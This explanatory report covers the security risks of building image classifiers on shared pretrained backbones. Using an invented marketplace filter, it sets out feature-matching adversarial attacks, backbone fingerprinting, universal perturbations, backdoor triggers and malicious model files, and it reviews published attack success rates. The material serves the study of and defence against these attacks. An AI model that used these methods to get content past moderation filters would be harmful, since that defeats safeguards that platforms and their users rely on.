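# Security risks of widely shared pretrained vision models for non-expert users

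## How public image models are reused, and what an attacker gains from it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed set, such as flower species, people's names, or "allowed" and "banned". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers of simple arithmetic. The network's weights are the numbers that determine what this arithmetic computes. During training, a computer runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the right labels come out. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture (the plan of the layers) has the whole model and can copy it like any other file.

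Training a good image network from scratch takes more pictures and computing time than most people have. Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer image model, took about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors, according to *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018). Most builders therefore start from a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on a large collection of images and published. *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017), an official lesson for the programming library PyTorch, quotes course notes saying that very few people train such a network from scratch because few have enough data. Builders get pretrained models from a model hub, a site where anyone can download models and, on most hubs, publish them. One hub, Hugging Face, held around 2.1 million models of all kinds in January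 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026).

### Three ways to reuse a model

Reuse is possible because an image network divides into two parts. The long first part turns the picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector. For ResNet-50, a popular model, the list has 2,048 entries. Few of them mean anything a person could name, but pictures with similar content tend to give similar lists. The short second part, the classification head, decides the class from the feature vector. In the simplest case it does so with one multiplication and one addition:

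s = W·g(x) + b

Here x is the picture, g(x) is its feature vector, and W and b are the weights of the head. The result s holds one score per class, and the system predicts the class with the highest score. A backbone is a pretrained image model reused as the base of another system, called the downstream model. Some papers call the backbone the Teacher or the encoder, and the downstream model the Student.

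Using the published model unchanged takes the least work. This works when the model already has the labels the user needs, or when it is a model such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text and can sort photos by class names the user types in.

Users with classes of their own usually replace the head and train only the new one on their own pictures. The backbone stays frozen, meaning its weights remain exactly as published. Takhirov's *(beta) Quantized Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* describes this as using the network as a "fixed feature extractor". For two classes on top of ResNet-50, the user trains 2 × 2,048 + 2 = 4,098 numbers and leaves about 23.5 million unchanged, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

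Full fine-tuning also starts from the published weights, but it continues training on the user's data and may change every weight. A middle option is to freeze the early layers and train the later ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, note that this partial training becomes the more practical choice as models grow.

Wang and colleagues tried the three kinds of training on four tasks and measured how often the resulting models were right:

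| Task | Pictures the backbone had learned from | Frozen backbone, new head | Early layers frozen | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | Faces | 98.55% | 98.00% | 75.85% |
| 1,000 irises | Everyday objects | 88.27% | 88.22% | 81.72% |
| 43 traffic signs | Everyday objects | 62.51% | 96.16% | 94.39% |
| 102 flowers | Everyday objects | 43.63% | 92.45% | 95.59% |

The usual advice is to freeze the backbone when the new task resembles the old one, and the face and traffic-sign rows fit it. The iris row is an exception, since a close-up of an eye looks nothing like an everyday object. That task had only 16 training pictures per person, and with so little data, changing more of the weights made the results worse. The flower row probably makes freezing look worse than it is, because the same researchers reached 82.25% on the same 102 flowers with a different frozen backbone.

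People with few pictures need a pretrained model to get a working system. Wang and colleagues also trained a recogniser for the 65 faces with only 10 pictures of each person. With pretrained weights it was right 93.47% of the time. The same architecture with random starting weights did about as well as guessing, which for 65 people means roughly 1.5%. This is a favourable case, because the backbone had already learned from 2.6 million photos of other faces. With 50 pictures per person, the model reached 97.69% when the backbone was frozen, but only 19.1% when they trained two more layers. A user with this little data therefore has little choice but to freeze the backbone, which is also the arrangement that most helps the attacks in the next section.

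From here on, this report uses an invented example of a small online marketplace that wants to screen sellers' pictures for banned goods. Its web developer, who has never studied machine learning, has 5,000 photos that staff have labelled "allowed" or "banned". That is far too few to train a network from scratch but plenty to train a head, so the developer downloads a well-known public model and adapts it. Some sellers want to get banned goods past the resulting filter. Real sellers have the same motive. *EVADE-Bench* (2025), a collection of Chinese e-commerce listings for testing automatic moderation, describes sellers who crop and distort product images to hide rule violations.

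### What a copy of the backbone is worth to an attacker

Instead of cropping an image by trial and error, an attacker can calculate how to alter it. The result is called an adversarial example, an image changed, often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies it. With a copy of the weights, the attacker can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output, change all the pixels slightly in the useful direction, and repeat. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) explain in *Balancing Transparency and Risk* that publication matters because the attacker can do all of this privately on the public copy, then send the finished image to the real system.

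Researchers describe such attacks with a few common terms. The perturbation budget P is the largest change that the attack may make to an image. The attacker must keep d(x′, x) below P, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and d is a measure of the difference between them. Researchers use different measures for d, so budgets from different papers are hard to compare. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. For a banned item at the marketplace, the two are the same because "allowed" is the only wrong answer. If the developer later splits the banned goods into classes such as weapons and medicines, the seller needs a targeted attack to get the item classified as "allowed". The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. An adversarial example transfers when it is computed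 on one model and succeeds on another.

How well an attack works depends on what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), distinguishes three levels. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole target model. In a black-box attack the attacker knows next to nothing about it and can at most send it inputs and look at the answers. Grey-box attacks cover everything between; here the term will mean an attacker who knows the backbone and lacks the rest. (Wang and colleagues describe the same situation as a white-box Teacher and a black-box Student.)

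A public backbone can give attackers more than black-box access to a private system, though people who run such systems often assume that privacy prevents this. How much more depends on how the model is reused. If the marketplace runs a public model unchanged, a seller who guesses which one can run the complete system on a laptop and carry out a white-box attack. If the developer has trained a new head on a frozen backbone, the seller lacks 4,098 of about 23.5 million parameters. After full fine-tuning, the seller has only the starting weights and has to hope that training did not change them much. Hintersdorf and colleagues reasonably note that all these attacks remain possible to some extent without the weights, but are harder.

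### Three different threats

Adversarial examples are one of three dangers that come with a downloaded model. Non-experts easily confuse the three, and a defence against one may not protect against the others. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what the attacker has to control.

To attack a model that has not been tampered with, an attacker only needs to control the picture that the system receives, as every seller on the marketplace does. Knowing the backbone makes the crafted picture more likely to work. The attack does not alter the model, so it can work even if the developer downloaded a clean file from the original publisher, and inspecting that file will not reveal it.

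A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model's weights, and a trigger is the pattern in an image that sets it off, such as a small checkerboard in one corner. The attacker must plant the backdoor before the user gets the weights, either by publishing a doctored model on a hub or by slipping manipulated pictures into an honest publisher's training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that manipulating less than 10% of the data is enough for many applications. The attacker, or someone who has learned the trigger from the attacker, must then get a picture containing it into the finished system. NIST notes that in the research literature only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the later inputs. This makes them harder to arrange. They are also harder to notice, because a backdoored model handles ordinary photos normally and so passes the developer's accuracy test.

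Hiding code in the model file is a more familiar kind of attack. A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also carry instructions, which the user's computer runs while opening the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) studies this threat. The attacker must control the file that the user loads, but needs no picture. The marketplace could lose customer records and passwords on the developer's machine, whereas the other two threats produce a wrong label. A file format that stores only numbers would keep out such code but not a backdoor, which itself consists of numbers.

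### Why shared models attract attackers

The marketplace is so small that an attacker probably wouldn't design an attack just for it, and its developer might well expect no attack at all. But attackers have more reason to make the effort when many systems share a backbone, because one attack may work against several of them.

Suppose that an attack costs C to prepare, that it works on a share p of the N systems built on the same public model, and that each success earns the attacker v. The expected earnings are N·p·v, so the attack pays when

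N·p·v > C

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs $10,000 to prepare, succeeds against 40% of the systems that use a shared backbone, and earns $50 from each system it compromises. Each system is then worth $20 to the attacker on average, so the attack is profitable once more than 500 systems use the backbone. Small owners are therefore at risk even if none of them has anything worth $10,000 to an attacker.

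This calculation assumes that one preparation works against all N systems. If the attacker had to start again for each system, every attempt would cost $10,000 and bring in $20. Attacks on image models seem much closer to the shared case, but some work must still be repeated for each system. Wang and colleagues' program is reusable, but each picture needs its own computation, which took about two minutes on a single NVIDIA Titan Xp graphics card. Someone must also choose the picture and upload it. If this work costs c per system, the condition for profit becomes N·(p·v − c) > C. With c at $5, the threshold rises from 500 systems to about 667. If c is $20 or more, the attack loses money no matter how many systems share the backbone. Published code, however, lowers C for later attackers. Wang and colleagues built their attack partly from open-source implementations of earlier ones.

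The same researchers compare shared backbones to popular software libraries, where a single flaw exposes every program that includes the library. NIST likewise expects vulnerability to grow as organisations rely more on pretrained models. The calculation uses invented figures, so it is not evidence that anyone is carrying out such attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones. At the time of the survey, the marketplace was therefore more likely to suffer a stolen password, though the survey is old enough that it is unclear how far this still holds.

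### Why non-experts are more exposed

Attackers have access to the same public backbone whether an expert or a beginner downloads it. Much of the difference in risk between the two users comes from what happens after the download.

Beginners mostly keep the default settings in the instructions they follow. Wang and colleagues followed the tutorials of three large providers as a customer would. Google's froze the backbone by default, and its sample code had no other option. PyTorch's offered both freezing and full fine-tuning, and indicated that freezing gave higher accuracy. Microsoft's started with full fine-tuning. The resulting frozen models were vulnerable to the researchers' attack, even though a user who built them would have followed the instructions correctly. The tutorials date from 2018 or earlier and providers have changed a lot since, but people still tend to leave defaults alone.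 Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined how open-source projects use models that a public security database had flagged. They found no step that checked a model's origin in the recurring code patterns, and developers often relied on permissive defaults or turned protections off.

In the same study, 3,757 of the 16,977 flagged models (22.1%) still appeared in the code of at least one project. A mention in code does not prove that anybody runs the model, and the projects belong to developers in general, many of them surely skilled. But if professional developers miss such warnings, a marketplace with one web developer and nobody assigned to read security notices is unlikely to do better.

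The other gap is in testing. Newcomers to the field tend to judge a model by its accuracy on ordinary pictures, which doesn't measure how it handles pictures made to deceive it. People who know machine learning may not consider this either. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that worry about such attacks was associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035 on its two measures), but found no significant link with a background in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). The study had only twelve respondents, and the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is too small to support a conclusion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an older study based on interviews with 28 organisations, points the same way. It found that most of the practitioners interviewed lacked the tools to protect their systems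 against these attacks, detect them or respond to them.

A serious argument for using a popular public model is that many more people examine it than would examine anything the marketplace could build or buy cheaply. Hintersdorf and colleagues list the risks but point out that independent groups examine well-known open models and that the community can find and fix problems together. They judge that the benefits of large published models outweigh the drawbacks. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 public image classifiers in *SECURITYNET* specifically to try attacks and defences on them. Attackers might overlook an obscure model, but the researchers who could find its problems would overlook it too.

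The strength of this argument depends on the threat. Hidden code and backdoors sit in a particular file, so one person who finds them can warn everyone who uses it, and the more users a file has, the sooner someone is likely to look. NIST describes the known countermeasures against adversarial examples as empirical and limited, so there is often no fix to distribute. Even when a publisher releases better weights, they produce different feature vectors, and a head trained on the old vectors no longer fits. The marketplace's developer would have to learn of the new version, download it, retrain the head and test the result. Until then, the screening runs on the old backbone, which the sellers also have.

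## How an attack computed on the public backbone fools the system built on it

Suppose a seller on the marketplace wants to list a flick knife, but the filter keeps rejecting the photo. The developer built the filter by training a new head on a frozen public backbone, so the seller can download the backbone but has never seen the head. Wang and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. The seller picks a second photo that the filter accepts, perhaps of a teapot, and slightly changes the pixels of the knife photo until the backbone produces nearly the same feature vector for both. The altered photo still looks like a knife to a person, but the head receives only the feature vector, so it gives the knife roughly the scores it would give the teapot.

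The attack needs only one upload, and the second photo is easy to find because any listing already on the site has presumably passed the filter.

### Matching the features of another picture

Wang and colleagues call the knife photo the source image and the teapot photo the target image. Among all pictures that differ from the source by less than the perturbation budget, the attacker's program looks for the one whose features are closest to the target's. In symbols:

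minimise D(g(x′), g(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

Here x_s is the source, x_t is the target and x′ is the altered picture. As before, g(x) is the feature vector, d measures how much the picture has changed, and P is the budget. D is the straight-line distance between two feature vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

The program starts with the source image and adjusts its pixels step by step to make D smaller. To keep the picture within the budget, it adds a penalty, λ·max(d − P, 0)², to the quantity it minimises. The penalty is zero within the budget and grows quickly beyond it. A larger λ makes the limit stricter. Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 steps for each pair of pictures.

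For d they used DSSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and the patterns formed by neighbouring pixels. It ranges from 0 for identical pictures to 1. They also tried a pixel-by-pixel distance, but at a similar success rate it often left tattoo-like marks on the faces. With DSSIM and a budget of 0.003, they could not see the changes to the faces. They were judging their own pictures, though, and a suspicious moderator might notice more.

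Even for an untargeted attack, the program needs a target image. The researchers gave it five, from different classes, and kept the result that came closest to any of them. They counted any wrong label as a success, including labels outside those five classes.

### Why a secret head gives little protection

Each layer of a network receives only the previous layer's output. If two pictures have the same feature vector, every head gives them the same scores, however many layers it has. Even if the developer keeps the head secret, retrains it every week or trains it on confidential photos, the two pictures will still get the same label as each other.

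In practice the match is never perfect, because the budget limits how far the pixels can move. Wang and colleagues argue only the perfect case, but for the simple head s = W·g(x) + b, a little algebra shows how much error the attack can tolerate. Let w_i be the row of W that produces the score of class i. Suppose the target image belongs to class i, and that class i leads another class j by a margin m_j on the target image. The altered picture has slightly different features, and the difference is e = g(x′) − g(x_t). On the altered picture, the lead of class i over class j is then

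m_j + (w_i − w_j)·e

The second term can reduce the lead, but only by so much. If the length of e is at most δ, the term cannot fall below −‖w_i − w_j‖·δ, where ‖w_i − w_j‖ is the straight-line distance between the two rows of weights. So class i still beats class j whenever

m_j > ‖w_i − w_j‖·δ

If this holds for every other class j, the altered picture gets the target's label.

Suppose the filter gives the teapot photo a score of 5 for "allowed" and 3 for "banned", a margin of 2. Suppose also that the two rows of weights are a distance of 4 apart. If the seller's program brings the knife photo's features within 0.3 of the teapot photo's, the margin can shrink by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so "allowed" still wins by at least 0.8. The attack is certain to succeed as long as δ, the distance between the two photos' features, is below 2 / 4 = 0.5.

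The seller doesn't know the margin or the weights and so cannot check this condition. But for every head, the way to meet it is to make δ as small as possible, which the program already does.

The attack can also succeed well outside the bound, because the bound assumes that all the remaining error points in the worst direction. Suppose the head scores "banned" 2 points above "allowed" for the knife photo, and "allowed" 2 points above "banned" for the teapot photo. On a straight line from the knife's features to the teapot's, the "allowed" score minus the "banned" score rises steadily from −2 to 2. The label changes at the halfway point, well before the features match.

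Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, found that having the head gave an attacker almost no advantage. They trained several copies of ResNet18, a small image network, on ten classes of everyday pictures, and attacked one copy with images computed on another. One version of the attack used the second copy's head, and the other used only the distance from a picture's features to the average features of each class. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, accuracy fell to 11.01% with the head and 10.57% without it. At 4 steps the head helped slightly, with accuracy at 35.24% with it and 37.64% without it. In both versions the attacker knew the training pictures, which the seller does not.

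### The experiments of 2018

Wang and colleagues tested feature matching on the best model they had built for each of their four tasks. They used only images that the model had classified correctly and had not seen in training. For each task, they drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target images for the targeted attack and 1,000 source images for the untargeted attack. They set a separate budget for each task, between 0.003 and 0.01, low enough that they could not see the changes.

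| Task | Classes | Layers left as published | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 65 | All except the head | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 1,000 | All except the head | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | First 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 102 | None | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The face result is strong because the pairs were random, so the program often had to make a man pass for a woman or the reverse, or overcome differences in lighting, hair colour and skin tone. An attacker who can choose a similar-looking target would find this easier.

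The 100% success rate for untargeted attacks on irises is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any noise made that model give a wrong answer. The attack did nearly as well when the researchers matched the wrong layer. The targeted success rate is much better evidence, because noise would rarely push a picture into one chosen class out of 1,000.

For flowers, targeted success fell to 1.1% with the same budget as for faces. That is about the rate expected from picking one of the 101 wrong classes at random. Untargeted success was still 37.25%, which would matter to an attacker who only needs the system to be wrong.

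The attacker also has to choose which layer to match. When the developer has frozen only some of the layers, the best choice is the last frozen one. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded most often at layer 10, the last frozen layer. Training had changed the deeper layers, so they no longer matched the public copy. Earlier layers were a poor choice because they respond to edges and lines, and it is hard to give one picture another's edges without visibly changing it. On faces, matching layer 13 or later worked in at least 88.4% of attempts, but the rate fell to 1.2% at layer 10 or earlier.

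The researchers then attacked the models they had built from the three providers' tutorials. When the backbone was frozen, targeted attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time against Google's model, 99.4% against Microsoft's and 88.0% against PyTorch's. The budget for the Google and PyTorch models was 0.001, a third of the budget they used for faces.

PyTorch's tutorial model distinguishes ants from bees, so it has only two classes, like the marketplace's filter. The researchers also fully fine-tuned a version of it and expected the attack to fail, but it succeeded in 87.4% of attempts. They attribute this to the tutorial's short training, which makes only 25 passes through the data with very small adjustments, so the weights end up close to their starting values.

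The four main tasks differ in their images, backbones, number of classes and how much of the network the researchers froze. The ants-and-bees model is the only one for which they changed the training method but kept the task the same, and the change made a difference of 0.6 percentage points.

### Why fooling the backbone itself is usually not enough

A simpler attack would target the public model's label instead of its features. The published version of a backbone usually comes with its original head, so the seller could alter the knife photo until the public model mislabels it, and hope that the filter mislabels it too. Wang and colleagues tried this with a well-known white-box method by Carlini and Wagner. On all four tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the resulting pictures fooled the downstream model.

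Attacks that look for the smallest change that gives a wrong label stop just after the picture crosses one of the public model's boundaries between classes, but the new head draws its boundaries in different places. For example, a public model might separate cleavers from letter openers. A photo that has barely crossed that boundary is still a picture of a blade, and a head trained on "allowed" and "banned" has no boundary there. Feature matching avoids this problem because it aims for a place in feature space that the new head already assigns to the other class.

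The figure of 0.3% applies to attacks that make the smallest possible change. Abdelkader and colleagues also used a backbone's own labels, but their program pushed the picture towards another of the public model's classes for 80 steps, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. This raised the error rate of a downstream model with a frozen backbone from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, which accounts for about half of the increase. The rest shows that the public labels can be of some use to an attacker who knows nothing about the new classes.

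*Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022), a study of models inside Android apps, reports intermediate results. In its laboratory tests, pictures computed using only the public model fooled the downstream model in 4% to 34% of attempts. Each test used only 50 pictures, and the least successful method, Carlini and Wagner's, fooled the model with two of them.

An attacker may not need sample images from any of the downstream model's classes. According to *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, the pretrained model alone is enough to craft inputs that trigger each class with high confidence. The paper's experiments covered face and speech recognition. This makes little difference for the marketplace, since the site is full of sample pictures, but it matters more for a system that recognises a company's staff, where an outsider may have no photo of anyone on the list.

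### Finding out which backbone a system uses

Everything so far assumes that the seller knows which backbone the developer chose. Wang and colleagues found that a system's answers can reveal it. Their test uses the formula s = W·g(x) + b. For each candidate backbone, they computed an image whose feature vector in that backbone is almost entirely zeros. If the system uses that backbone, W·g(x) nearly vanishes and the scores are close to the constants b, which they found were almost the same for every class. If the system uses another backbone, the image produces the usual, very uneven scores.

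The test measures unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all values are equal and close to 1 when one value dominates. In trials of seven candidates on seven downstream models, with ten test images per candidate, the average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The test even distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 that have the same architecture but different weights.

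The method works only on frozen backbones. On the traffic-sign and flower models, where training had changed some or all of the layers, every candidate backbone gave a value of more than 0.839. This result also helps an attacker, because it suggests that the system is harder to attack or that its backbone is not among the candidates.

The test also requires a numerical score for each class. If a marketplace returns only "accepted" or "rejected", the seller has to guess the backbone. This may not be difficult, because 24 of the 27 fine-tuned image-recognition models that Huang and Chen found in Android apps came from two versions of MobileNet, a public model family. A seller could prepare one picture for each of the most popular backbones and upload them one after another.

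An attacker who guesses the wrong backbone may succeed much less often, but how much less depends on the guessed and actual backbones. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested attacks on detectors of synthetic images. Attack images computed on one backbone fooled a detector built on another in about 56% of attempts for one pair of backbones, but in only 8% to 10% for some other pairs.

### Fine-tuned models in Android apps

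Wang and colleagues attacked only models they had built themselves, because they considered it unethical to attack customers' models. Huang and Chen studied finished products. They collected 63,112 apps from Google's Android store and found 394 that contained models in TensorFlow Lite, a format for running neural networks on phones. They set aside 280 that used only Google's standard vision models, unchanged. Of the remaining 114, 53 contained a public model that the app's developers had trained further. Huang and Chen fooled 38 of those 53, or 71.7%.

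These attackers knew more than the seller does, because an app that works offline has to contain its model, and anyone who installs the app can extract it. The researchers call their attack grey-box because the model's format kept them from computing useful pixel changes directly on the extracted copy. Instead, they compared the app's model with public ones to identify its backbone and see which layers the developers had retrained. They then trained a substitute model on the same backbone to separate two of the app's classes, used it to compute altered pictures, and gave those pictures to the app.

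In three apps that they describe in detail, they altered 50 pictures of one class and counted the wrong answers:

| App | How its developers trained the backbone | Pictures that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer recognition | All layers retrained | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Traffic sign recognition | Frozen | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Banknote recognition for blind users | Last 28 layers retrained | 28 of 50 (56%) |

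The app that had changed its backbone most was the easiest to fool. Three apps are too few to show a trend, and the researchers do not compare their pictures with plain noise, to which the skin model may have been sensitive. But Huang and Chen got a similar result in a laboratory test. The basic version of their attack succeeded in 50% to 58% of attempts when they retrained between 10 and 60 layers of a MobileNet backbone, compared with 36% when the backbone was frozen. Their stand-in model could imitate the target because they knew how its developers had trained it.

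The 71.7% figure is the share of apps that the researchers' pictures could deceive. It does not measure how often an attack on one of these apps would work. Most of the apps where the attack failed may still be vulnerable. Some had no file listing their classes, and for others the researchers could not find enough pictures of a rare subject such as prostate cancer, but a determined attacker might get past both obstacles. The 280 apps with unchanged Google models were not necessarily safer, since an unmodified public model is open to white-box attacks.

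### A larger test with a simpler attack

By 2025, developers could choose from many backbones that had learned without human labels, for example by colouring in grey photos or working out how far a picture had been rotated. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) built 352 downstream models from 21 of these backbones for four sets of pictures: two of everyday objects, one of flowers and one of pets. They either froze the backbone or trained all of its weights, and added one or three new layers at the end.

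Each model then served as the target for attacks computed on the other models built from the same backbone. Each of the about 20,000 resulting pairs represents an attacker who has built a stand-in and guessed some of the developer's choices correctly and others wrongly. Guessing wrongly whether the developer had frozen the backbone weakened the attack most, followed by not knowing the developer's pictures. Whether the head had one layer or three mattered least, which fits the argument that a head cannot separate pictures whose features match.

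They also tested an attack without any stand-in. It uses only the backbone and needs no target image. Its loss function is

L(x, x′) = 1 − cos(g(x), g(x′))

The cosine between two feature vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so L is 0 for an unchanged picture and grows as the features turn away from the original. The program first adds a little random noise to the picture, because L is at its minimum at the original picture and gives no direction to move in. Then it repeatedly shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases L, while keeping each pixel within a set distance of its original value.

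This method pushes the features away from where they started without choosing where they end up, whereas Wang and colleagues' method pulls them towards those of a chosen picture. The bound for feature matching therefore doesn't apply here. If the classifier has many classes, the features will often end up in the wrong one. But the marketplace's filter has only two, so it may still classify a knife as "banned" even after its features have moved a long way. The seller would do better to match the knife's features to those of the teapot.

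Arakelyan and colleagues report that this simple attack beat nearly all of the stand-ins and came close to white-box attacks. In a further test on one backbone, an attacker who had only its public weights did at least as well, on average, as one who knew every choice the developer had made but lacked the weights.

Arakelyan and colleagues' comparison does not support their claim that the attack also outperforms strong black-box methods that are allowed many attempts. They tested it against Square Attack, which changes random squares of a picture, checks the system's scores after each change and keeps whatever helps, but they allowed that method 10 queries per picture. *Square Attack* (2019), the paper that introduced the method, allowed 10,000, which was standard in the field. With that limit, the method fooled a normally trained ResNet-50 on every picture the model had classified correctly.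 It took 73 queries on average and a median of 11, so with a limit of 10 it would have succeeded on no more than half of those pictures. Arakelyan and colleagues write that black-box methods need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries.

Ten attempts may still be realistic for someone attacking a real website. A marketplace would probably notice a seller who uploaded 10,000 images of the same knife, and Square Attack needs numerical scores that the site may not show. The comparison supports a narrower claim, that an attacker who can make only a few attempts does better with the backbone than without it. That claim is also the more useful one for small systems.

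Their success rate also calls for caution because it counts every altered picture that the target labels wrongly, including any it would have got wrong without the attack. In the paper's table of averages, the rate for several backbones is about 89% on a set with ten classes and about 99% on a set with a hundred. A model guessing at random would mislabel 90% and 99%. The attack may therefore have wrecked these models completely, or some of them may never have worked well. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only correctly classified pictures.

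### Does full fine-tuning protect the downstream model?

The 2018 flower experiment suggests that full fine-tuning nearly stops the attack, but Arakelyan and colleagues say their backbone attack works however the developer trained the model. A user choosing between freezing the backbone and fine-tuning it needs to know which claim is correct.

The two papers' numbers are compatible, even though their conclusions contradict each other. An attack that pushes features away from the original is untargeted, so it should be compared with the 2018 figure of 37.25%, not 1.1%. Both teams used the same collection of 102 flowers. For those pictures, Arakelyan and colleagues' averages range from about 25% to 50% across the 21 backbones, and the 2018 figure falls in the middle. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the averages combine frozen and fully trained models, and the two teams measured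 both success and the size of the changes differently.

A second part of the answer is how far fine-tuning moved the weights. Wang and colleagues trained the flower model for 150 passes through its pictures with a learning rate of 0.01. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The ants-and-bees model had 25 passes at 0.001, which is a sixth as many passes with adjustments a tenth the size. People call both full fine-tuning, but they are very different targets for an attacker who has the original weights.

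Arakelyan and colleagues also found that training all the weights made attacks from stand-ins much weaker, while the attack from the plain backbone remained effective. This is surprising because a stand-in has had more preparation. A likely reason is that full training moved the target and the stand-in away from the published backbone in different directions, so the backbone may be closer to the target than the stand-in is. Huang and Chen did well with stand-ins on retrained models, but they had the target's own weights to compare with.

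The skin cancer app that Huang and Chen attacked is further evidence against relying on fine-tuning. Its developers had retrained every layer. Huang and Chen say their attack's 94% success rate was 56.67% higher than that of an older attack that uses only the public model, so the older attack must have succeeded about 60% of the time.

Researchers now tend to assume that these attacks survive fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) includes this assumption in its description of the attacker, and also specifies that the attacks are untargeted. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) also assumes that the effect lasts through fine-tuning, but it sets a stricter goal than earlier work of this kind, counting an attack as successful only if the system gives the label the attacker wanted. These statements describe what an attack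 should achieve, so they are weaker evidence than a measured success rate, but they do show that specialists no longer treat fine-tuning as a defence in itself.

The marketplace's developer has 5,000 photos, roughly as many as the flower model had, and could train long enough to change the weights substantially. But a developer who follows a tutorial will probably stop when accuracy stops improving. With two classes and a good backbone, that may happen early. The model would then resemble the ants-and-bees model, where full fine-tuning lowered the attacker's success rate from 88.0% to 87.4%.

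## How exposed systems built on current image models are

The networks that Wang and colleagues attacked in 2018 are no longer the obvious starting point for the marketplace's filter. Newer backbones have learned from many more images, and developers use them for much more than classification, so attacks have changed too.

### The backbones people download

CLIP is probably the easiest image model for a beginner to use. A few lines of code are enough to start classifying pictures with a small version (Hugging Face, *clip vit base patch32*). In April 2026, Hugging Face's model listing showed 28.8 million downloads of a larger version over an unstated period. It also showed 2.44 million for FashionCLIP, a clothing version that a marketplace might well choose, and 831,000 for BiomedCLIP, a medical version. These figures do not count users, because a download only means that somebody fetched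 a model's files (Friedman, 2026, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*). A server that fetches them every night would add 365 downloads a year.

Meta's DINO models learned from unlabelled pictures and output only features, so developers add whatever head they need. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests DINOv2, the second generation, on classification, finding similar pictures, estimating depth and segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to each kind of object). SAM, also from Meta, outlines whatever object the user clicks on or draws a box around, so a shop could use it to cut products out of their backgrounds. ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet and MobileNet sort everyday objects into 1,000 classes, and the smaller ones run on phones. YOLO detectors draw a box around each object and label it, often in live video.

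Some users depend on a shared backbone they never chose. For example, PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, is built on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP.

Attackers need to prepare for relatively few backbones. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, though this figure covers models of every kind, including language models.

### One pattern for many pictures

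The feature-matching attack on the knife photo needs a new computation for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and then adds to any picture. If F(x) is the finished system's answer for picture x, the attacker looks for a pattern δ such that

F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) for most pictures x

while no colour value changes by more than the budget. In the earlier calculation of an attacker's profit, this brings the repeated cost c close to zero, because adding a ready-made pattern takes almost no work.

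A pattern that fools the public backbone may fail once a user has fine-tuned it. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, avoided much of this problem by attacking the layers that training changes least. Edges and textures look much the same in photos of cars and of cats, so fine-tuning leaves the early layers that respond to them nearly as published. Ban and Dong's program looks for the pattern that makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible:

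maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² over many pictures x

Here f₁ is the output of the first layer. The exaggerated response obscures the details that later layers need. The best version of the program was also trained on random noise of varying brightness and contrast, because users' pictures can differ a lot from those the backbone was trained on.

The patterns could change each colour value in an image by at most 0.05 of the colour range, or about 13 steps out of 255. Ban and Dong tested them on ten downstream tasks for each of three backbones, and the average success rates were 72.2%, 77.8% and 95.3%. They counted every wrong answer as a success, including those the model would have given without the pattern. For the backbone with the lowest average, success ranged from 11.4% on photos of house numbers to 95.0% on breeds of cats and dogs.

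Ban and Dong also tried an older universal pattern on that backbone, one computed to fool a particular classifier. It succeeded on 88.1% of pictures from the backbone's own task but only 43.9% downstream. A simple version of the first-layer pattern succeeded on 37.4% of pictures from the original task and about 67% downstream. To explain the difference, they compared the pixel changes that each attack computed from different pictures. The average cosine similarity between these changes was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the older one. The changes that the first-layer attack computed from one picture were therefore useful for the next, even when the subject was different.

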